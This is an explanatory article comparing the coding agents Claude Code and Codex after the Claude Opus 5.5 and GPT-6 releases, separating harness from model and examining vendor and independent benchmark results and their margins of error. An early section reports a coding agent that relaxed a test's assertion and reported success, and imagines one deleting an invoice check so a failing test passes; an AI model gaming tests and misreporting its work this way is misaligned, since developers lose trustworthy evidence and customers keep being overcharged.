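# Claude Code and OpenAI Codex compared after the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6

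## The two agents and the models released in September 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, programs in which an AI model reads a software project's files, edits them and runs commands until a task is done. Imoh (2026), in *Claude Code or Codex?*, says both can scan a codebase, edit files, run commands, fix errors and finish long tasks on their own, and concludes that neither is automatically better. In September 2026 OpenAI released the GPT-6 family and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and new comparisons followed within days.

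Many of those comparisons are hard to use because Claude Code and Codex are programs, but the numbers people quote about them often describe models. The difference is easiest to see by following an agent through a small task.

### One bug fix, step by step

For example, an online shop offers free shipping on orders of €50 or more, but a customer who buys exactly €50 of goods is charged €4.90 for shipping. The shop's developers have a test for this case, a short program that places a €50 order and checks that the shipping charge is zero, first in the cart and then on the invoice. The test fails, so a developer opens a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and asks the agent to fix it.

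The agent first searches the project for the word "shipping", then opens the test and the file that calculates the charge. In that file it finds a line that waives the charge when the total is greater than 50, but the shop's rule is to waive it when the total is greater than or equal to 50. The agent plans to change the comparison and run the test, and then does both.

The test fails again, but at a later check. The cart now shows zero, while the invoice still shows €4.90. The error message gives a file and a line number, so the agent opens that file and finds that somebody copied the faulty shipping rule into the invoice code. It corrects the copy and runs the test a third time, and the test passes. The agent then runs the project's other tests in case the change broke something elsewhere, and writes the developer a short summary of what it did.

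The programming here is simple. A chatbot that only suggests code could have produced the first edit, which looked right. The agent got further because it ran the code, detected that its answer was incomplete and went back to fix it.

The loop also has a weakness, because the agent can edit the test. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a guide to 36 tools, opens with an agent that fixes a failing test and reports success. The developer then finds that it also relaxed the assertion (the line that states what the result must be) that had caught the bug. In the shop, the agent could delete the check on the invoice, and the test would pass while customers kept paying €4.90. OpenChamber discloses that it has a conflict of interest because it builds one of the 36 tools, but it is still true that a passing test is good evidence only if the agent left the test unchanged.

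### Tokens, context windows and effort

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the companies bill by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once.

An agent uses tokens quickly because the model keeps no memory between steps. At each step it has to reread the session so far, including the instructions, the files it opened, its edits and the test output. Suppose a session opens with 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. After 30 steps the session holds 70,000 tokens, but the model has read about 1.17 million, counting the text it reread. The companies reduce the cost with prompt caching, a lower price for rereading text they have already stored. When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, the program can replace the earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. This lets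 the work continue, but the summary may leave out a detail, such as the fact that the shipping rule exists in two places.

Length can also change a price comparison. The French review site Le Recul found in *Meilleure IA pour coder* that GPT-6 Sol, the middle model of OpenAI's new family, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, except beyond 272,000 tokens. A large codebase can exceed that length.

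The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Reasoning also uses tokens, so more effort generally makes an answer slower and more expensive, and possibly better. The shipping bug probably needs little effort, while a bug that appears only when two customers order at the same moment may need a lot.

Changing the effort setting can reverse a conclusion. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) attributes Anthropic's advertised 40% saving over the previous model, Opus 5, to the default effort setting; at maximum effort, Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5. Le Recul concluded that Opus 5.5 at its default setting beats GPT-6 Sol at its maximum. Buyers therefore need to know which effort setting produced a result for either model.

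### Model and harness

In the shop example, the model only produced text, some of which was a request to open a file or run a command. The program around the model carried out the request and sent back the result. Developers call that program a harness. It gives a model its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are models. OpenChamber advises its readers to separate the harness from the model before they compare anything. It adds that some products on its list run an agent themselves, while others only provide an interface to someone else's.

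The harness can make the same model look worse. Suppose the second test run prints 3,000 lines, and the harness passes on only the first 200 to save tokens. This cuts the line about the invoice, which the model needed to find the second copy of the rule. Or suppose the harness requires permission before each command, and the developer is away. The work then stops until the developer returns.

"Claude Code against Codex" can therefore mean several things. Some comparisons are really of the models, as Le Recul says its own is. Others test pairs, each harness with a model from its own maker. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex*, which predates the September releases, tested Claude Code with Opus 5 at the "xhigh" effort setting and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at "max". Both pairs scored 67 on its coding index. Comparing the harnesses alone would require running the same model in both, which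 neither Le Recul nor Artificial Analysis did.

Comparing Claude Code running a Claude model with Codex running a GPT model can't show why one side won, because it tests only two of the four combinations of harness and model. If Claude Code with a Claude model wins by five points, the model may account for all five. Or the model may add eight points while the harness loses three, which would make Codex the better harness. Repeating the test would not settle this, since every repetition changes the model and harness together. Only testing the other two combinations would help, and even that might not separate the two effects cleanly, because a model may work best in the harness its own maker tuned for it.

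The difference between an agent and its model may not matter much to a buyer who subscribes to one of the products and keeps its maker's model, because a fair test of the two together answers the buyer's question. It matters more to a reader who has to judge a claim. Dupple's *Codex vs Claude Code in 2026* has the two agents in its title, but the first of its key facts is that Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra, the top GPT-6 model, on a benchmark table published by Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5. That result may well bear on the agents, but it ranks only the models.

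Artificial Analysis names the harness, the model and the effort setting on each side, which is the minimum someone else would need to check the result. But "xhigh" and "max" are two companies' labels, and they may not represent comparable amounts of reasoning.

### Where the products came from, and who gets them

Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 as a terminal program, and OpenAI followed with Codex that spring. Imoh recommends Claude Code to people who want to work hands-on in a terminal, and Codex to those who would rather hand tasks off to the cloud and run several agents at once.

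Lellouche (2026), in *Et si le futur d'OpenAI n'était pas ChatGPT... mais Codex ?*, reported in June from an OpenAI event in France that Codex, which began as an application for developers, should eventually include all the functions of ChatGPT. Counts of "Codex users" may therefore come to include people who never write code.

According to Dupple's comparison, dated 25 September, OpenAI includes Codex in every ChatGPT plan from Free to Enterprise, while Anthropic includes Claude Code only in its Pro plan and above. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a copy of Anthropic's plan list from 22 August, also lists Claude Code first under Pro, with code generation in the chat window under the free plan.

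A plan gives access to a program, but the model and effort level can vary between sessions. A colleague's report that Codex solved a problem and Claude Code failed is therefore of little use unless it includes the model and effort level used in each session.

### The September releases

OpenAI went first, releasing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of its three GPT-6 models, in the first half of September. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published on 14 September, treats both models as already launched. Claude Fable 5.1 was then Anthropic's top model for the general public.

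| Date (2026) | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| By 14 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| By 14 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Press reports a delay to its next model, GPT-6.1 |

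The busiest day was 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI completed its GPT-6 range with two cheaper models, Sol and Luna. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as a model for long-running coding agents, research and professional work. *Claude Opus 5.5 et GPT-6 Sol sortent le même jour* (Lellouche, 2026) points out the awkward timing, since Anthropic had called for a slower AI race only days before. Anthropic's announcement openly calls Opus 5.5 the company's first release since that appeal.

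Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model a major advance on Opus 5 and puts it level with Fable 5.1 on most work. It cites an early tester who used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that Anthropic estimates would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Anthropic also asked the model to cut the loading times of every page in a web application, and reports that it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts.

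These results are impressive, but the company chose which ones to publish. LeMagIT's *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol et Luna* (2026) judged the performance gains of all three models incremental and the price cuts more significant. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a model that roughly matches Fable 5.1 for much less money advances the frontier only slightly but is a large improvement for someone who had been paying for Opus 5.

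On 23 September, Le Recul found no independent programming leaderboard that had measured either Opus 5.5 or Sol, and noted that neither company had compared the two models. Assessments from that first week rely heavily on the companies' own figures.

Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents it as a faster and cheaper companion to Opus 5.5, strongest at well-defined everyday tasks and at fixing bugs. By that description, Sonnet 5.5 would suit something like the shipping error better than Opus 5.5. The release also made some recent advice out of date. Dupple's *Claude vs ChatGPT for Coding in 2026* covers Opus 5.5 but still names the older Sonnet 5 as the main model for most developers' daily work.

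On 29 September, *Alors qu'Anthropic présente Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI retarde son nouveau modèle* (Furno, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back another model for safety reasons. The article's tags identify it as GPT-6.1. A comparison from the last week of September that names only "GPT-6" should therefore mean Astra, Sol or Luna. It matters which one, because Sol costs twenty times as much per token as Luna at the prices Franzen lists.

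### The claim to test

Journal du Net's article found the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models dominant in code, raw reasoning and science, but still markedly different in use. It covers the models Astra and Fable 5.1, not the programs Codex and Claude Code, and it appeared eight days before Opus 5.5 and Sol. Imoh makes a similar point about the agents, finding that their core features are similar and that the choice depends on how a person works.

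The claim about Claude Code and Codex is that, with the September models, they perform about equally well on benchmarks but differ in how they work, what they cost and who uses them. The first part could be wrong if independent tests show that one agent and its model are clearly stronger. The second could be wrong if the differences in use are mostly habit, or if they disappear with the next update. Both parts will also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November 2026 and Anthropic has moved on to Claude Fable 5.2.

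## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's own benchmark tables show

Anthropic's launch table for Opus 5.5 lists it at 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line jobs, and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. That gap needs explaining if the September models perform about equally well. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published earlier that month, had called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Both companies published figures to support their claims, with footnotes that affect how strongly the figures support them.

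### What a Terminal-Bench task looks like

Terminal-Bench is an open project with more than 100 contributors. Each task gives the agent written instructions, a computer to work on and a time limit, and the agent must produce a finished file. According to the project's notes on version 3.0, that file may be a patch to source code, a database snapshot, a compiled program, a formal proof, a music score, a CAD drawing or a set of business decisions. Because the score covers more than programming, a team that only builds web shops should give it less weight than its usual label, "agentic coding", suggests.

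When the agent stops, the system copies its files to a separate container, where a checking program passes or fails them. The agent with the shipping bug could have passed its test by deleting the check on the invoice. Agents can't reach the checking program here, which rules out many tricks of that kind. They have internet access, and the organisers rely on telling them not to look up solutions, which the organisers report works surprisingly well.

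Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. The team fixed 19 of version 3.0's 74 tasks and removed eight, including two whose solutions had become public and two that all the latest models solved every time. It also gave every task the same eight-hour limit, so that slow machines and tight deadlines would distort the results less. OpenAI and Anthropic both help pay for the leaderboard runs, according to Terminal-Bench, so the funding gives neither an obvious advantage.

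The version number matters when comparing scores. Anthropic's older Opus 5 resolved 43.5% of the tasks in version 3.0, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported, and 51.8% on the public leaderboard for version 4.0. An article that compared one company's 3.0 score with the other's 4.0 score could show a gap of about eight points between models that perform equally well.

### Who ran each model

Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 test itself and took Astra's score from OpenAI, so the 8.5-point gap compares results from two separate experiments. According to Anthropic's notes, Opus 5.5 ran at "xhigh" effort and Astra at "high", the settings at which each model scored best.

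Several parties have tested Opus 5, so its scores can be used to check the companies' tables. On the public leaderboard, Opus 5 scores 51.8% running in Claude Code with five attempts at each task. It scores 52.3% in Anthropic's own setup, and OpenAI lists it at 52.6% in its table for Astra. These scores are within a point of each other, so there is no sign that Anthropic inflated Opus 5's score or that OpenAI understated it.

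The GPT figures are harder to check. OpenAI says only that it ran its models in its research environment or through its API, the interface through which developers' programs use a model. Neither is quite the same as Codex. Results from an older version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, show how much this can matter:

| Model | Maker's own figure | Maker's coding agent | Terminus 2 (neutral harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
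| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

The makers' figures come from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), and the others come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. GPT-5.5's three scores span almost ten points, which is more than Opus 5.5's lead over Astra. Anthropic's figures were also higher than the leaderboard's, by almost four points for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were nearly tied when each ran in its maker's agent, but Fable 5 was about two points ahead in the neutral harness.

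According to another footnote, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched on. When they stopped the model, Opus 4.8 took over for cybersecurity tasks, and Opus 5 for biology and for work on developing language models. Some of the answers credited to Opus 5.5 may therefore come from these older models. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered the scores, which is plausible because both substitutes are weaker. Customers whose products make the same substitution would get roughly the same performance.

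The most relevant version of this test for someone choosing between the two products runs each model in its maker's agent. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a leaderboard from a company that helped with Terminal-Bench, does this at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 resolved 64.8% of the tasks (±3.1 points) and Astra 58.2% (±2.8), which reduces Anthropic's lead from 8.5 points to 6.6.

### How much of the lead could be luck

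Each of the 66 tasks is worth about 1.5 points, so 8.5 points equal between five and six tasks. Agents also don't solve the same tasks every time. Anthropic gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5, about what five independent attempts at each task (330 in total) would produce. If Astra's score is equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(2.6² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points.

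The lead is then 2.3 times its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly one time in fifty. If the margins on Snorkel AI's leaderboard are standard errors, the evidence there is weaker, because the lead is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

The errors describe how the results might vary if the same models tried the same 66 tasks again. They don't account for the choice of tasks, and a different 66 might suit Astra better.

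Both companies also picked the best effort setting after seeing the results. OpenAI says the scores in its Astra table are the maximum at any effort, and Anthropic also reported the maximum for Terminal-Bench. This raises scores slightly even if effort makes no difference. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings and each run has a standard error of 2.6 points. The best of the five runs will be, on average, about three points above the model's true level. Most of this increase cancels out when both companies report their best setting, but not when one company's best score is compared with an outsider's test of the rival at a single setting.

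Opus 5.5 and Astra nearly tie on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is compatible with a real lead for Anthropic on the harder version 3.0. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ran both models in the same harness, Terminus 2, and got 87.64% for Opus 5.5 and 87.27% for Astra, so a difference in harness can't explain the near tie. But version 2.1 had become too easy to separate strong models well. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on it and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0.

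Anthropic's lead on Terminal-Bench is therefore probably real but moderate, and its size depends on the setup. Newer models have since caught up. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

### CursorBench 4.0 and AutomationBench

Franzen also lists CursorBench 4.0 among the coding tests on which Opus 5.5 did especially well. Cursor makes a code editor with its own agent, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, 3.2, as Cursor's evaluation of coding inside that harness. Opus 5 scored 70% on that version. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 at maximum effort except where it notes otherwise, and it notes no exception for CursorBench.

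CursorBench runs rival models in Cursor's harness, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. But it doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, so a good score is most useful to someone who plans to use Claude inside Cursor. Cursor also controls the test, so its results are harder for others to reproduce than those from Terminal-Bench, whose tasks anyone can download and run with one command.

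AutomationBench tests business workflows rather than programming. Zapier, which sells automation software, ran the Claude and GPT models itself and allowed no substitute models, so an attempt counted as a failure whenever Anthropic's safeguards stopped Opus 5.5. The Terminal-Bench results in Anthropic's table follow a different rule, under which an older model could finish the task when that happened.

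### OpenAI's table for Astra

OpenAI published its table before Opus 5.5 existed, so the rivals in it are older Claude models. These are its coding results, in percent except for the last row, which is an index:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 37.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 72.7 |
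| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 60.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9 | – | 57.8 | 50.3 | 42.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index 1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | – | 67.2 | 65.1 |

OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering, but Astra leads in only three of the six rows in this table, and a Claude model leads in the other three. Most of the margins are tiny. On DeepSWE, Astra is 0.4 points ahead of Opus 5, and on the main FrontierCode test it is 0.1 points behind. It leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench, but chance could easily produce that gap given the errors Anthropic reports for that test.

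Astra's clearest win is on database migrations, but those tasks are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't inspect them or run a rival's model on them. The same is true of the page-loading test that Anthropic ran on Opus 5.5.

OpenAI also gave Astra extra instructions on FrontierCode to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, and avoid creating unnecessary test files. These resemble part of the instructions the model gets in normal Codex use, and OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the benchmark. But OpenAI mentions them only for Astra, so Astra's 3.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the extended test may partly reflect better instructions.

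The table is stronger evidence of progress among OpenAI's own models. Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench is more than 20 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's score, a gap far too large to be explained by luck or the choice of effort setting.

### OpenAI's comparisons for Sol

GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI promoted it mainly as good value. Its comparisons, as *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) relays them, use a different Claude model or effort setting from one test to the next:

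| Test | GPT-6 Sol | Claude model chosen for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.8% at max effort | Fable 5, 69.9% at its best |
| FrontierCode | Level with Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline set | 60.5% at xhigh effort | Opus 5, 60.3% at medium effort |

Each comparison may be accurate, but readers can easily infer too much from them. On DeepSWE, OpenAI compared Sol with Fable 5, although its own Astra table lists Opus 5 almost four points higher, at 73.7%. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, OpenAI used Opus 5 at medium effort, although the Astra table lists that model's best score as 70.2%. Comparing models at similar scores is a fair way to show that Sol does the same work for less money, but it doesn't show that Sol is as capable as Opus 5.

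GPT-6 Sol also appears to do worse on DeepSWE than the model it replaces, GPT-5.6 Sol, which has 72.7% in the Astra table, 3.9 points higher. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50%*, wrote that Sol and Luna improve on their predecessors' benchmark results. That may well be true overall, and OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on FrontierCode. But a developer who already used GPT-5.6 Sol for work like the tasks in DeepSWE had reason to test the new model before switching.

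### No common test for Opus 5.5 and Sol

Le Recul correctly notes that neither company compared Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Sol. The GPT models in Anthropic's notes are Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The simplest explanation is that both models came out on the same day.

Both companies compare their models with Fable 5.1, but the comparisons are too loose to show whether Sol and Opus 5.5 are about equal. OpenAI says that Sol matches Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, which is a single benchmark, with Fable 5.1 at one effort setting. Anthropic says more generally that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, which allows for exceptions. According to Franzen, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's table.

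A few years ago, SWE-bench Verified would have provided a common measure. It consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code and writes a fix, which is checked against the project's tests. Le Recul reported that the benchmark's leaderboard stopped accepting entries from commercial labs in November 2025. Companies can still run the public problems and publish their own scores, but readers would again have to check who ran each test and how. OpenAI's Astra table doesn't include SWE-bench Verified.

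### Sonnet 5.5 and the token limit

Six days after Opus 5.5, Anthropic released the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, which scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. That is 4.2 points above Opus 5.5 and almost seven times the 10.3% scored by Sonnet 5, the previous model in the line. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Anthropic's mid-range model overtook its more expensive one.

Part of the explanation is probably that Sonnet 5's score was misleadingly low. The Terminal-Bench team noticed that Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, and thought it might have helped. A model that reaches a limit before finishing fails the task, even if it could otherwise have solved it. If Sonnet 5.5 mainly improved at finishing within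 the limits, its score could rise much more than its programming ability.

Sonnet 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5 is also uncertain. If both scores have a standard error of about 2.6 points, a 4.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, with both models in Claude Code at maximum effort, Opus 5.5 leads Sonnet 5.5 by 64.8% to 61.8%. Sonnet 5.5's two scores are 8.8 points apart, slightly more than the lead over Astra in Anthropic's launch table.

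### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The harness made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model works out the rules of games it has never seen. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, uses that harness for every company's models.

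OpenAI says in a footnote that it used its own harness and changed two settings, but it doesn't name them. It says the changes better match real use and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That is a reasonable defence if the question is how well Astra can do with a suitable setup, since customers also want their software to get the best results from a model.

It is a weaker defence of the table, where OpenAI puts Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two scores were public before Astra's launch, and the footnote about changed settings covers only Astra. In the standard harness, Astra still scores about twice as high as Opus 5, so the ranking doesn't change, but its lead falls from almost 70 points to about 32. Opus 5 might also do better with settings Anthropic chose for it.

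## What tests by outsiders found

Between September and November 2026, several organisations other than Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of Claude and GPT models on programming work. Some ran each model in its maker's own agent. Others ran every model in the same harness, so differences between harnesses could not cause a gap like the one between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. Most of these tests are small, so luck can easily move a score by several points.

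### Ten tasks from private company code

Many coding benchmarks use open-source projects, whose code and fixes may be in a model's training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this by using private code the company licensed from other businesses. The code comes from products that include an events app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. Because the code is private, outsiders can't inspect it or rerun the test.

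In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to its invoices. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others have an outside provider calculate the tax on each sale by destination, and a few collect no tax. Exempt customers always pay no tax. If the provider rejects an address, the service must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After the customer pays the invoice, the service must file the sale with the provider. The agent gets all this in one paragraph and has to find the details in the code. This is far more work than fixing the shipping error, but an agent can fail in the same way, by fixing one code path and missing another.

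Specific Labs ran eight pairs of model and harness on ten tasks, with eight attempts at each task. That makes 640 rollouts, or complete attempts, and 80 for each pair. A checking program decided whether each attempt passed. The last column below converts the published percentages into attempts:

| Model | Harness | Resolution rate | Attempts passed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% | 31 |
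| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% | 13 |

Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, but passed only four more attempts than Astra in Codex. Astra passed only two more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models. Specific Labs did not test Opus 5.5, so Real-SWE gives no direct evidence about it.

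Every model ran in its own maker's harness except GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which ran in Claude Code. It passed eight fewer attempts than Fable 5.1, which ran in the same harness, so the difference must come from the models or from luck. Specific Labs ran no model in both Claude Code and Codex, so its results can't show which is the better harness.

### How wide the margins are

The usual 95% margin for a pass rate p, measured on n independent attempts, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5.1 on Real-SWE, p is 0.388 and n is 80, which gives a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. Its true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 49%, a range that includes Astra's 33.8%. The five-point gap between them is even less certain, because both scores could be off. If all the attempts were independent, the margin on the gap would be about 15 points.

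That is still too optimistic, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. An agent that gets the tax rules right or wrong in one attempt will probably do the same in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of attempts by 1 + 7r, where r is the correlation between two attempts at the same task and 7 is one less than the number of attempts per task. If r is 0.5, the 80 attempts are worth about 18 independent ones, and the margin on Fable 5.1's score grows to about 23 points. If an agent always got the same result on a given task, repeating the task would add no information, and the margin would be about 30 points.

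The wide margins are the relevant ones for most buyers, because their codebases differ from the one tested. Running the ten tasks another hundred times would show very precisely how well each agent does on them, but little about how it would do on another company's tasks.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, and a hard task lowers both scores, so comparing the agents task by task removes some of the noise. But with ten tasks, one agent has to win almost all of them for the result to be convincing. Ignoring ties, two equally good agents would split the tasks 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, and 9–1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time.

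The table has a larger gap between two OpenAI models in the same harness. In Codex, Astra passed 27 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 13, a difference of 17.5 points. That exceeds the margin of about 13 points for independent attempts, but correlation between the attempts could still make the result inconclusive.

### DeepSWE, with every model in one harness

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve had the tasks written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have been trained on them. A hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves, without requiring a particular solution.

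Every model attempts each task four times in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source harness, without internet access. Datacurve counts an attempt as a failure if the agent runs out of time or exceeds its context window, but excludes attempts that fail because of a fault at the model's provider. The current version, 1.1, keeps the original 113 tasks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the update removed unreliable tests from some tasks and left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

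The two companies' September scores were almost identical. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 74.1% and Opus 5 at 73.7%. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks Datacurve's own run of Astra, recorded on 22 September, directly below an entry at 74.2%, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure. Opus 5.5 came out the same day, and Le Recul found that the DeepSWE ranking did not yet include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol.

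The 0.4-point difference is effectively a tie, because it is smaller than any estimate of the margin of error. For a score of 74%, that margin is about eight points if each of the 113 tasks counts once and about four if all 452 attempts were independent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The June leaderboard listed margins of four points for Claude Fable 5 and six for GPT-5.5, but these measure only how much a score varies when a model repeats the same tasks.

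DeepSWE may also no longer separate the best models. Anthropic's later Fable 5.2 averaged 74.3% over five trials in the company's own run, barely above what Opus 5 and Astra had scored two months earlier. The harness may have differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, if a newer flagship model gains almost nothing, a tie on this benchmark is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

The two companies' models differed much more clearly in cost per task. On the June leaderboard, Fable 5 at maximum effort cost an average of $21.63 a task, and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort cost $7.23. They took a similar number of steps, 88 and 82, but Fable 5 wrote about 119,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 about 46,000. Fable 5 scored 70% and GPT-5.5 67%, a difference within the margins of error, but Fable 5 cost three times as much. These costs don't apply to Opus 5.5 or Astra.

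Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on the same tasks in Codex at maximum effort, and it scored 68%, six points below the figure in OpenAI's table. The harness, the effort setting or chance could explain the difference. Codex doesn't seem to lower scores in general, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72% in it, about the same as in OpenAI's table. For someone who plans to use Astra in Codex, 68% is probably the more useful number.

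### Changes that a maintainer would accept

FrontierCode grades coding agents on whether a project's maintainer would accept their changes. Code can pass its tests and still be rejected, for example because it duplicates an existing function. Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also sells Devin, a coding agent that competes with Claude Code and Codex.

More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Some grading criteria are blocking, meaning a solution that fails any of them scores zero. If a solution passes them all, its score depends on the remaining criteria.

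Version 1.1 had 100 tasks. Version 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October, has 132. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and each task has more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness, for example by checking whether the agent fixed every instance of a bug. An agent that corrected the shop's shipping rule in the cart but missed the copy in the invoice code would fail that check, even if nobody had told it about the invoice code.

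Cognition's results list models, each at its best effort setting, and not Claude Code or Codex:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

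Opus 5.5 led Astra by 1.3 points on version 1.1 and by 2.7 on version 2.0, but both gaps are small for tests with 100 and 132 tasks. All six models scored within eight points of each other on version 1.1. On version 2.0, which is harder, the other four fell at least 14 points behind Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra therefore scored close together even on a test that can clearly separate strong models.

Astra's score on version 1.1, 53.3%, matches the figure in OpenAI's launch table, so both may come from the same run. If that run included OpenAI's extra instructions for Astra to do things that earn credit on the benchmark, Opus 5.5's real lead on version 1.1 may have been larger.

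Cognition sells a product meant to overcome the weaknesses of coding agents, so it has a reason to argue that those weaknesses are still serious. It has no obvious reason to favor Claude over GPT, or the reverse. It also probably did not design the new test to favor itself, since SWE-2, which appears to be the latest of its own SWE models, fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

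### Claude Code and Codex on a wider mix of tasks

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis comes closer to testing the two products, because it runs Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. On 9 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 62. Opus 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.

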